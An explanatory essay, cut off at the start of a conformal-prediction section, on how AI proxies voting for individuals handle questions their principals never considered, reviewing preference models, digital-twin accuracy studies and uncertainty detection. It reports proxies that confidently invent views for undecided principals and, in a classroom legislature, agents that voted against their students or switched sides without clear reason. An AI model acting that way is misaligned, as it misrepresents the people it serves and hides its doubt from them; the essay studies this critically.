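# What a personal value proxy should do on questions its principal never considered

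## What a personal value proxy is and when a question is new to it

A personal value proxy is an agent, usually an AI system, that makes decisions or casts votes for one person, its principal. It predicts her choices using a preference model, a model of her values learned from what she has said and done. This can be as simple as a page of notes about her, or a list of her past votes, that a language model reads before it answers. Researchers and technologists have proposed such proxies for shareholders, for citizens with long ballots and for members of online organisations, mostly because people have more decisions to make than time to make them. Any of these proxies will eventually face an unconsidered question, one on which its principal has given no instruction and, on the evidence available to the proxy, has formed no view.

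Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed proxies of this kind in a post on X on 21 February 2026. He wanted them for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies whose members vote on spending and rules, often with more votes for those who hold more of the organisation's digital tokens. A DAO may face thousands of decisions in fields where few members have expertise. Rodrigues (2026) reported in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* that many members don't vote or hand their votes to large token holders. Buterin would instead have each member run a personal language model, trained on her past messages and stated values, that votes for her. If the model were unsure how she would vote on an important issue, it would give her the relevant context and ask. The NEAR Foundation, which supports another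 blockchain network, has a similar plan. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, applies nearly the same rule to citizens. The proxy need not consult a voter whose past behaviour makes her position clear, but it asks her clarifying questions when it cannot determine that position with confidence.

A proxy that meets a question its principal never considered can extrapolate, ask her or abstain. Extrapolating means acting on a prediction of what she would choose, even though the question lies outside the proxy's evidence. Abstaining means taking no position for her, whether by not voting, casting a formal abstention or leaving things as they are. Under Buterin's rule, an agent asks when it is "unsure" and the question is "important". It is less clear what the agent should do when it is unsure about something minor. It could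 guess or abstain, and there may be a great many such cases among thousands of votes. Both "unsure" and "important" are harder to apply than they look, as an example will show.

### A shareholder and her proxy

Shareholder voting is a convenient test case because the choices are mostly yes or no and there is a real need for proxies. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposed AI proxies for people who own shares through mutual funds. Fund managers currently vote those shares with little idea of what the investors want. Some fund companies now let investors choose a ready-made voting policy, but only 2% of those eligible took part in Vanguard's pilot programme.

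Suppose a small shareholder has rated 20 past proposals for her proxy. All of them concerned disclosure (should the company publish what it spends on lobbying?) or cost (should it pay for an outside audit of its suppliers?). The proxy has learned that she likes disclosure and dislikes high costs. A new proposal is about whether a company may train AI on its employees' recorded voices. Cost is relevant, since recordings the company already holds are cheaper than recordings it would have to buy. But so is whether the workers have agreed to this use of their voices, and none of her 20 ratings bears on workers' consent.

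Her proxy will produce an answer all the same. Fulay and colleagues write the preference model as a function that returns a probability,

P(y = 1 | x, p),

where x stands for what the proxy knows of the shareholder's preferences, p for the proposal, and y for her vote, which is 1 if she supports the proposal and 0 if she opposes it. The function gives a number for any proposal anyone feeds into it. A fund could round that number to a yes or a no, or leave it as a fraction and add the fractions up, weighting each investor by the size of her holding. Fulay and colleagues do warn that a model fine-tuned only on environmental and social proposals might fail in other domains. The notation has a further limit, which matters more here: y can be 1 or 0, and there is no value for a shareholder who has no view. Suppose the proxy returns 0.55 on the voice proposal. Rounding turns that into a yes vote,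 and the fund's records will show no difference between this yes and one she has held for years.

Experiments often have the same gap. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) studies whether AI representatives should do what voters would choose or what is best for them. Its prompt for predicting votes gave a language model a written profile of a person and a policy proposal, and required a reason and a vote of "Yes" or "No". The results therefore could not identify people who would have honestly answered "I've never thought about it".

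### What "unsure" can mean

A probability near one half could reflect any of three quite different situations.

The principal may have an unrecorded view, meaning one she holds but the proxy has not seen. For example, the shareholder may have told a friend last year, in a conversation the proxy cannot access, that no employer should keep recordings of its staff for any purpose beyond the original call. The proxy's guess is then simply right or wrong, because she already has a view and asking her would reveal it.

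She may instead have an implied view, meaning that she has never considered the question but her settled values imply an answer. Suppose the new proposal had asked the company to publish its water use, at trivial expense. She has never thought about water, but she has supported every cheap disclosure proposal put to her. The proxy can argue from her values to a yes, and she could check that argument and accept or reject it. Fulay and colleagues describe an investor who generally backs climate initiatives but makes exceptions for the industry she works in. If our shareholder works for a water utility, the inference about disclosure may fail for a similar reason. The proxy can therefore give reasons for its prediction, possibly good ones, but the prediction is a conclusion about what she is committed to, not a report of an opinion she already has.

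The difficult case is a principal who has not yet formed a view. Suppose the shareholder wants costs kept down and also feels, vaguely, that people should have some say over the use of their own voices, but has never had to choose between the two. She votes no if she first reads an interview with a call-centre worker whose voice is now used to answer the phones without him, and yes if she first reads the company's estimate of the savings. She would be sincere either way, so before anyone asks her, there may be no correct answer to predict. AI Frontiers makes the general point in discussing the harm proxies could do to democratic habits: political preferences "don't magically appear in our heads", ready for an AI to discern, because people create them through education, discussion and debate.

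There may still be a fact about what the shareholder *would* say if someone asked, but her answer could differ depending on whether she had ten seconds with the ballot or a week of reading. Bioethicists have argued for years over a similar problem, because doctors and relatives often have to decide for patients who can't speak for themselves. One influential standard, substituted judgment, has them choose as the patient would have chosen if able. *What the patient would have decided* (2006) argues that this standard, as its supporters usually state it, is indeterminate because it does not specify how competent the imagined patient is supposed to be, so it offers little or no guidance.

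Supporters of substituted judgment have tried to supply the missing facts with a theory of conditionals. Wrigley's *The Problem of Counterfactuals in Substituted Judgement Decision‐Making* examines their attempt to define a correct judgment through possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been. On a common version of the theory, "she would vote no if asked" is true when the principal votes no in all the situations most like the actual one in which someone asks her. This works well when her view is merely unrecorded, because she gives the same answer however the question reaches her. When she hasn't formed a view, she may vote yes in some of those situations and no in others, depending on what she happened to read that morning, and then neither "she would vote yes" nor "she would vote no" is true. Someone could force a result by fixing the exact wording, the reading matter and the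 time allowed, and a proxy might even become good at forecasting her answers under those conditions, but whoever fixed them would have helped to choose the answer.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) defines part of this distinction more precisely. A query is determined when the stated preferences settle its answer. For example, someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* prefers *a* to *c*, even if she never compared the two. This is a simple example of the implied case. If no such chain connects two options in either direction, the query is undetermined. The definition concerns only the preferences the model has received. A chain may be missing because the shareholder never recorded a view or because she never formed one, and a proxy working only from its file can't tell which by logic alone.

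Language models do poorly even on the part that logic covers. Hosseini and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, matched pairs of determined and undetermined queries. Accuracy was much lower on the undetermined queries and fell close to zero in several settings. The gap was smallest when an item was missing from a list, and widest when nothing was missing and the model had to work out that no answer followed. A proxy faces roughly the latter task when it has all of a person's values on file and they still don't settle the question.

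All four models also went wrong on queries that offered two bundles of items, neither of which was better item by item. They almost always ranked the bundle with the single most-preferred item higher, even when it held only that item and the other held 20, and they seldom mentioned that they were assuming anything. A proxy that did the same would decide the voice proposal by the shareholder's strongest recorded preference, say low cost, and would report no doubt.

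Letting the models answer that the information was insufficient helped only in part. When they compared items using incomplete rankings, this option made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at detecting questions the rankings left open, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet began to choose it even when the answer could be worked out from the rankings. Newer models may well do better, and ranked lists are much simpler than people's political views. Still, an agent can follow the rule "ask when unsure" only if it can tell when it is unsure.

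*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes agents applying a rule of this sort outside the laboratory, on a public website of the same name where AI agents take part in debates for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of her views. It periodically looks through the open debates and joins only those where it judges that its memory is sufficient to represent her. The opinions agents wrote this way were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the specific topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, though almost all of the agents had a substantial memory. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were partly giving the model default, the answer a language model gives when it has no information about the principal. The evidence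 is only suggestive, because similar opinions can still be accurate and only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews. If they are right, though, agents were judging that they knew enough about their users and then writing much the same thing for all of them.

### What "important" can mean

Different measures of a question's importance can give different answers. One measure is the shareholder's financial stake. Her holding is too small to swing the vote or to justify an evening with the documents, so the voice proposal hardly matters on this measure, and her proxy would never ask her anything. Another is the effect on other people, and the proposal could matter a great deal to the employees, at least. A third is the strength of her own convictions. AI Frontiers suggests this measure when it describes a hypothetical assistant that asks for a citizen's direct vote on the issues she cares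 about most.

Judging a question's importance by her convictions is circular, though they seem the natural standard for an agent that is supposed to represent her. The proxy learns what she cares about from its preference model, which contains nothing on workers' consent. Because it has never seen her react to such a question, it has no grounds for rating the question as important to her. It may therefore be least likely to ask about the subjects on which it has the least information about her views. She could give it a list of topics to raise with her, but that would help only with the topics she thought to list.

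### Prediction and authority

Even if the proxy can predict her answer, it might not be entitled to act on the prediction. A husband can't fill in his wife's ballot, even if he is nearly certain how she will vote.

Proposals for AI representation tend to move from predicting people's choices to making choices for them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on AI models of individual citizens, remarks that if these models represent political preferences accurately enough, letting them decide for citizens "seems a natural next step". It then gives reasons for hesitation that would hold even if the predictions were perfect. Political systems contain conflicting interests that the technology can't escape. People confident in their proxies may stop trying to understand what they are voting for. A proxy also needs so much personal political information that it creates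 new opportunities for manipulation.

The shareholder's proxy might also have permission to vote on the voice proposal without a good basis for predicting her answer. This would happen if she had told it to vote as it thinks best on anything she hasn't mentioned, a grant that lawyers call discretionary authority. Or she might have asked it to handle "proposals like these 20", and the proxy, having since read her messages, might be 95% sure she would vote no. But it would still be unclear whether her instruction covered the voice proposal, and more data about her values would not settle that.

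Fulay and colleagues treat the power to authorise a representative and hold it accountable as fundamental to representation, and they propose that AI proxies notify shareholders of each vote, explain the reasoning and accept corrections. The hope is that a principal effectively keeps control of her proxy if she can see and correct what it does. Habermolt similarly lets users edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points each of them to an action worth checking. Agents hosted on the site had submitted opinions for 91 users, and 8 of those users had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been content with what their agents said, or may never have looked.

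## How a model of one person is built and how well it predicts unseen answers

A number like the proxy's 0.55 on the voice proposal comes from a preference model, which a developer can build in three main ways. The developer can fit a utility function to the shareholder's past choices, put her own words and answers into a language model's prompt, or fine-tune a language model on what she has written. When her data don't cover a subject, the method determines where the answer comes from.

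### Three ways to build the model

A utility function assigns every option a score, with higher scores for the options a person prefers. The usual way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the form that developers of language models use, where someone chooses between two responses, y⁺ and y⁻, to a query x:

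P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The left side is the probability that she prefers y⁺. On the right, r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a score 0.2 higher for y⁺ gives 0.55. Fitting the model means adjusting r to maximize the probability of the choices she made.

For the shareholder, x is a proposal and the two responses are yes and no. Suppose "no" always scores zero, while the score for "yes" is a weighted sum of the information a proposal would disclose, the money it would save and its effect on workers' consent. Her 20 ratings determine the first two weights fairly well. But none of those proposals affected consent, so the third weight was multiplied by zero every time, and any value for it fits her record equally well. If the model sets that weight to zero and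 the savings on the voice proposal are worth 0.2, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.55. If she would take off 2 points for using people's voices without asking them, "yes" scores −1.8 and the correct probability is 0.14.

The fitting procedure has to assign the third weight some value. One common technique penalises large weights, which sets it to zero and so treats her as indifferent to consent. Another starts from weights fitted to other people, which gives her roughly the average person's view of consent.

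Ordinary chatbot training averages out people's differences by fitting a single function r to everyone's choices. Personal versions estimate a separate function for each user, but this is hard to do from a small record. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Personalized RewardBench*, using 2,830 pairs of answers to users' questions. Both answers in a pair were good, but only one met the criteria of the user who had asked. A Bradley-Terry model fine-tuned for the task picked the right answer 57.5% to 60.9% of the time, depending on the subject area, compared with 50% for guessing. Each user appeared with only one question, so the model had little data on any of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.94% in its best area without seeing anything about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute such scores to the overlap between what individuals want and what people in general want.

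The second method needs no fitting. The developer places an interview transcript, a set of survey answers or a list of past votes before the question, and instructs the language model to answer as that person would. The result is called a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) give a Bayesian description in which the language model supplies a prior expectation of how anyone might answer, and the personal data shift it. When the data have no bearing on the question, the twin's answer stays close to the model's default.

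A twin may often have to answer questions that its source interview gives no basis for answering. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared two-hour interviews with the survey questions that the twins built from them had to answer. The interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The twins also answered the remaining questions, about half the total, for which the interviews gave no such basis.

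Fine-tuning changes the language model itself, though to save computing, developers often train only a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged. Training on a person's emails or posts can teach the model her vocabulary, her habits of argument and any opinions she expressed. On a subject she never wrote about, the opinion presumably still comes from the original model, but in her tone of voice. A principal checking her proxy's reasoning could find such an opinion harder to catch than the same one in a chatbot's usual prose.

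### Accuracy and people's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer twice, so we can't expect a twin to match them perfectly. Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and views. The participants then took the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality test and a set of economic games, and repeated them all two weeks later to show how consistent their answers were. In the original 2024 results, twins built from the interviews predicted participants' survey answers about 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later.

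That figure is less impressive than it sounds. In a later rerun with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, interview-based twins matched 69.4% of the participants' survey answers, and the participants matched 79.5% of their own, a ratio of 87%. But always picking the most common answer in the sample, without knowing anything about the individual, would have scored 59.3%. The interviews therefore covered half the distance between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. Adding each participant's other survey answers raised accuracy to 72.8%, about two-thirds of the distance.

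A smaller model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on interviews and surveys did even better, at 75.2%, but its training included other participants' answers to the questions it had to predict. A proxy might have similar data if thousands of other shareholders had already voted on a proposal, but it would have none for a question that was new to everyone.

The data from those interviews are not public, but *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a public alternative. Its 2,058 American participants answered about 500 questions over three rounds, on topics including personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money, and answered some of them again in a fourth. Each person's model, or twin, was given most of that person's answers and had to predict the rest, which came from 17 tasks: 16 classic experiments on judgement and a study of which products people would buy at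 which price. The twins' accuracy was 71.72%, which Toubia and colleagues report as 87.67% of the participants' test-retest accuracy of 81.72%.

The baseline is high here too, partly because the scoring gives credit for near misses. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when its human answered 5 scores 0.833. Random guessing scores 59.17%, which is 72% of human consistency by the same ratio. Toubia and colleagues also tried about a dozen variations, including fine-tuning, which scored slightly lower at 69.61%.

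Averages like these can hide large errors on questions of value. One task described a flu that kills 10% of the people it affects and a vaccine that kills 5%. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. In another task, about 45% of participants supported more deportations, while 74.1% of the twins opposed them. Proxies with this tendency would cast many votes against their principals' wishes and still have respectable overall scores.

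### How much of the accuracy is personal

Peng and colleagues gave the same twins a harder test. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or accept the use of algorithms in hiring. Many of the studies were new or unpublished, so their results were less likely to be in the language model's training data. They also compared the twins with two baselines that the earlier work lacked, twins given only 14 demographic facts about each person and a language model given no personal information.

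The twins scored 0.748 when given all 500 answers, 0.746 when given only demographics, and 0.734 when given no information about the person. The difference between the first two scores was not statistically significant. Nearly all the apparent accuracy therefore came from the language model's general knowledge of how people answer.

The full data did help more on a second measure, the correlation between twins' and humans' answers across people. It averaged 0.197 with the full data and 0.145 with demographics alone. This correlation can improve without the individual answers getting any closer. For example, two people of similar background might rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each. The right order may be enough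 for a market researcher, but a proxy has to cast one person's vote, and ranking her correctly against other people isn't much use if the proxy votes no when she would vote yes.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the person it modeled. Correlations were lower on political questions, which is discouraging for using proxies to vote.

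Newer models have not clearly fixed this. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested several of them, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, similar to earlier results. Correlations on individual items were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce.

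Under-dispersion does the most harm to people who are unlike the average. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), using 125 Facebook users who had taken a personality test. Their models read each user's posts, fewer than 900 words on average, and filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that user. The researchers then gave the models the same questionnaire without any posts.

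On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, the model Gemma had an average error of 0.49 with users' Facebook posts and 0.47 without them. A random draw from the population's scores had an error of 0.68, but Gemma beat that even without the posts, so beating it doesn't show that Gemma learned anything from them. The posts helped GPT-4 a little, reducing its error from 0.58 to 0.50. But even with them, its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of these users were fairly open, so a model that assumes everyone is will do well on average. The posts helped in some other cases, such as halving Llama's error on agreeableness, but not consistently. Better systems would probably do better, since these models were old or small and a few hundred words of posts is thin evidence, but judging them by average error would have the same problem.

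Park and colleagues' rerun provides stronger evidence that a twin can reflect the particular person it models. Twins built from interviews and surveys agreed with their own humans on 73% of questions and with an uninformed model on 64%, whereas Peng and colleagues found that twins agreed more with the uninformed model. The spread of the twins' answers was 87% of the human spread, up from 70% for demographic twins. Richer data and a stronger model seem to have improved the twins on this survey.

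The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in the economic games, in which participants chose how much real money to keep, share or entrust to others. Twins with the full interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values turn into behaviour when something is at stake. Most of what a proxy would do for its principal involves decisions with something at stake.

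Twins can also give an opinion when the person would answer "don't know." *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) simulated older Europeans' answers on retirement and personal finance. Twins with only demographic data gave too few wrong answers and too few "don't know" responses. Twins with about 175 of a person's answers came closer to the human pattern, but they were still too accurate and still avoided extreme answers. A twin that rarely answers "don't know" for people who don't know will tend to supply views for principals who haven't formed any.

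### Thirty students and ten proposals

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (2026) describes an exercise similar to the shareholder's situation, run in a class at Stanford's business school. Two of the class's assistants, Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, co-wrote the paper. Thirty undergraduates voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing what their answers were for. In class, each student trained an agent by talking to it. A program stored each student's statements in a file and added that file to the prompt of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which then voted on the same ten proposals.

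The students trained their agents in very different ways. One began with a paragraph on the issues she cared about most, including labour and inequality, and answered about 20 questions before noticing that they kept returning to the issues in her paragraph. She then asked for ten rapid questions that the agent expected her to find hard, and some of these were about gun control and healthcare. Another student answered only a few questions, then had the agent argue with him about his values and summarise what it had learned as they went. Both agents matched all ten votes.

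A third student answered just five questions, but at length. For each he gave a rule, the evidence to use, the exceptions and the cases to which the rule should not extend. For instance, his approach to emissions also covered pollution and deforestation, but not corporate environmental and social policies, which he wanted handled by a separate logic. Such limits are unusually useful to a proxy because they mark where extrapolation should stop. The account describes him as betting that his agent would do well in the areas his rules covered and miserably outside them, but doesn't give his score.

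The fourth student let the agent choose the questions. After ten of them, he asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on matters he hadn't yet answered. It replied that he wanted companies to be transparent but didn't want rules that constrained them. He thought this was exactly right, though he had never put it into words. Any principal could ask her proxy how it would vote on matters she hasn't answered, and so see its guesses while they are still easy to correct. A fifth student skipped the interview and had the agent write a statement of her values from the newsletters she read.

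On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time. The account gives odds of about 1 in 4,600 for two perfect scores if the agents had been flipping coins, although for 30 agents the figure is nearer 1 in 2,450. A better comparison assumes that every agent had a 62% chance of getting each vote right, in which case two or more perfect scores would turn up in about one class in 40. That is still rare enough to make the two successful methods worth trying again, but ten votes per agent are too few to show which method is best, and all 300 votes concerned the same ten proposals.

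The account also gives no score for an untrained agent, which Peng and colleagues' results suggest might have come close to 62%. The students did not vote twice, so nobody knows how consistent they were. The account says of the class that "on many issues, we were not sure what we thought".

The following week the class put the agents into a simulated legislature, where they voted on the three most divisive proposals and could sell their votes for tokens. One agent voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. Another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. That student suspected that her training hadn't given the agent enough to defend her position under pressure. Yes and no answers don't show how strongly someone holds a view, and a test that counts matching votes can't detect that this information is missing.

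### Holding out a subject instead of a question

Most of these tests hide some of a person's answers and ask the model to fill them in. If researchers choose the hidden questions at random, the model can usually still see several answers on the same subject as each hidden one. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a German household survey, randomly assigning 728 questions to build the twins and 183 to test them. About 30 of the test questions concerned housing, household equipment and services, and for each of these the twin could use up to 110 other answers in the same category. The best twins reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59. Twins scored up to 10.8 points higher than a model with no personal data.

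In Peng and colleagues' new studies, personal data added 1.4 points. Kinzinger and Hartmann think the gain was larger in the German survey because it carries more information about individuals, and they may well be right. The two projects also used different language models and different kinds of test. The German project filled gaps in a questionnaire, while Peng and colleagues went back to people with new studies. A proxy facing a question its principal never considered is in the same position as in those new studies, or a worse one, so the smaller gain is probably the better guide to how much personal data will help.

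Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, distinguish questions that a respondent skipped but others answered, questions that a survey left out in some years, and questions that nobody was ever asked. Using five decades of General Social Survey data, they found that their models predicted answers well for years when the survey had omitted a question, but only modestly well for questions absent from the data altogether.

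A fair test of a proxy would therefore hide a whole subject from the model. To find out how the shareholder's proxy will handle the voice proposal, a developer could collect her votes on many kinds of proposal, hide every vote that concerns employees, build the model from the rest and predict the hidden ones. The developer should also put the same questions to a model with no personal data and to one with only demographics, to measure what her data contributed. She should answer the questions twice, with "I have no view" among the options. The results should be reported separately for people whose views are far from the average, because the overall score can be high even if the model predicts all of them badly.

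Existing work meets parts of this standard. Garzón and colleagues tested their twins on questions from a separate European survey, but that survey publishes only national totals, so they couldn't check whether a twin answered as its own human would. Ma and colleagues cover three subject areas but don't train on one and test on another.

*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers collected 28 to 44 days of daily logs from 42 people, on subjects such as food, work, exercise and shopping, and added synthetic events to fill the gaps. Each person also answered 100 questions about preferences that the logs don't state outright. Given the full log but no written profile, the best of 54 language models chose the right answer from four options 55.0% of the time. The researchers then removed all events from one area of life and asked about that area, or kept only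 that area's events. They describe the transfer between areas as uneven and sometimes noisy. The main test gives no marks for abstaining, so a developer who used it to choose a proxy would favor models that are willing to guess.

Some methods carry over to new subjects better than others. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) fine-tunes a model for each user with a method meant to work across subjects. The method's score still fell by 5.98 points in unfamiliar domains, but the drop was 47.9% smaller than the comparison method's. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) writes a summary of the user's preferences in plain language. It reports that a summary drawn from her behaviour in one setting, such as the recommendations she followed, can improve a chatbot's replies to her in another. She can also read a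 written summary and strike out what is wrong.

Better methods can't solve the whole problem, because people vary from one subject to the next. *Multi-TAP* (2026) examined whether online shoppers who buy expensive products in one category of electronics also do so in others. Between some categories, such as car equipment and GPS devices, only about 31% did. Park and colleagues similarly warn that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth conducting to predict how someone exercises. The shareholder's proxy could be right that she cares about money when the question is an outside audit, but learn very little from that about whether she cares about it when saving money means giving her fellow workers less say in decisions.

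## How a proxy can tell that a question lies outside its evidence

A proxy that can't predict the shareholder's view of workers' consent could still serve her well if it noticed that it couldn't. A predicted probability near one half can be a sign that the question is new, but it can also have an unrelated cause.

### Noise and ignorance

People's choices are noisy. The shareholder might back a lobbying report in March and reject a nearly identical one in May because she was tired or had just seen an auditor's bill. A proxy's data may also be insufficient to determine what she values. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More data about her reduces only the epistemic kind. After a thousand ratings on executive pay, a proxy might still give her a 0.5 probability of supporting the next pay proposal, even on a familiar question, because her votes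 on pay really do go either way. Only epistemic uncertainty rises when a question falls outside the subjects she has rated.

A Bayesian linear model shows by how much. The proxy starts with a probability distribution over her weights and narrows it with each rating. Leaving cost aside, suppose that

rating = w₁ × disclosure + w₂ × consent + noise,

where each weight starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. Each of her 20 past proposals raised or lowered disclosure by one unit, and none affected consent. In this model the precision of a weight, which is 1 divided by its variance, simply adds up. The starting distribution contributes 1 to the precision of w₁ and each rating contributes another 1, for a total of 21, so the variance of w₁ shrinks to 1/21. Every rating multiplied w₂ by zero, so its variance is still 1.

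Now suppose the voice proposal includes a promise to publish how the company uses the recordings, so that it changes disclosure and consent by one unit each. Uncertainty about the weights gives its predicted score a variance of 1/21 + 1 = 22/21, which is 22 times the 1/21 for a familiar disclosure proposal. Adding the noise raises the variances to 43/21 and 22/21, a ratio of less than two, so a proxy that monitors total uncertainty would miss most of the signal that the new question lies outside its evidence.

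This calculation depends on which features the shareholder's proposals varied, not on how she rated them, so a developer could work out where the proxy will lack evidence before she rates anything. Two thousand more ratings on disclosure would leave the variance of w₂ at 1, while one rating of a proposal that changed only consent would halve it.

The usual output of a preference model doesn't show any of this. Suppose the expected score is 0.2 for both the familiar proposal and the new one. Passing scores through the sigmoid and averaging over the uncertain weights gives a yes vote probability of about 0.55 for the familiar proposal and 0.54 for the new one. The difference appears only in the spread. Moving the score one standard deviation either way gives probabilities of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for the familiar one and 0.3 to 0.8 for the new one.

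Some personalised models keep track of their uncertainty about a user's preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* represents each user's preferences as a distribution instead of a single estimate. It evaluates this method by expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On the PRISM dataset, the error fell from 0.084 for a Bradley-Terry model to 0.027. On a set of text summaries, it fell from 0.135 to 0.076 when there were few comparisons per user, but the advantage disappeared with more comparisons.

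### Lava

In robotics, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) was early to argue that a machine should be uncertain about features its designer didn't address. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She doesn't think about lava. When the robot later meets some, her reward function, taken literally, includes no penalty for it, so the robot drives straight through.

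Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, to be read in light of the world she had in mind. If her true weights are w, the probability that she would write the reward function w̃ for a training world M is

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃).

Here φ̃ lists how much grass, dirt and lava the robot crosses on average in M when it follows w̃, and β is larger for a more careful designer. M contains no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero and every possible weight on lava explains Alice's choice equally well. The robot should therefore stay as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, just as the shareholder's proxy should about consent. In the experiments, the robot sampled many sets of weights consistent with what Alice wrote, chose the path with the best worst case, and mostly avoided the lava.

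In a harder version of the experiment, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground. It did nearly as well when Alice's reward function used those measurements directly, but much worse when software first classified each patch as dirt, grass or target, because the software labelled lava as something familiar before it reached the reward function. A proxy that first classifies the voice proposal as a "cost" question would lose the evidence that it is new in the same way.

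Worst-case planning would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. They expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions. Their method also assumes that a weighted sum of the available features can come close to the true reward.

### When a concept comes apart

The shareholder's linear model could flag a lack of evidence about consent because someone had given it a feature for consent. A model with features only for disclosure and cost would classify the voice proposal as routine. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this problem model splintering. A concept works well in one model of the world, but a richer model splits it into parts that the old definition doesn't distinguish.

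One of his examples is a robot that sorts smooth red cubes from furry blue eggs. Rewarding it for counting red objects gives the same results as rewarding it for counting smooth ones until a furry red egg arrives. The shareholder's liking for disclosure could be ambiguous in the same way. In every proposal she rated, the company was disclosing something about itself, so her record fits both a desire to hold companies to account and a desire for more public information. Those two desires could lead to different ratings of a proposal to publish the salaries of named employees.

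Armstrong suggests such moments are good times for a machine to be cautious or ask for feedback. He adds that feedback may not be enough when preferences are fundamentally underdefined, as they are for a principal who has not formed a view.

With language models, developers have to rely on indirect signs that a question is new, because the models don't have a short list of features whose variances developers can read directly.

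### Disagreement between models

One sign is disagreement among several models of the same person. Models built in different ways should agree when her data settle a question, so disagreement suggests that the data don't settle it and the models are filling the gap differently.

Zerhoudi (2026) tested this on whole populations in *Wrong Together*. Six language models from four families predicted how people in 12 countries had answered 60 survey questions. An estimate counted as invalid if it was clearly off by more than ten percentage points. When the models estimated a single country's answers, invalid estimates showed more disagreement than valid ones 71% of the time; a useless signal would score 50%. For differences between two countries, the figure was 87%. Predicting one person's vote is more like estimating a single country's answers than estimating the difference between two.

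Disagreement does worse there because the models make many of the same mistakes. Zerhoudi estimates that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six models. When he measured part of that shared error in seven countries and subtracted it from predictions for the other five, the average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129. The disagreement scores didn't change because they had never reflected the shared error.

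Running one model many times is a poor substitute, because for five of the six models, variation between repeated runs barely beat chance at flagging that model's bad estimates. Using models from different companies may not help much either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used small classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from models' internal states. Pairs from different families wrongly agreed 8.9% of the time, and pairs from the same family 8.4%. If all the available models share the assumption that a cost-conscious investor won't mind about voices, a panel of them will vote yes unanimously.

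### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a more formal approach, converts a model's probabilities into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one.

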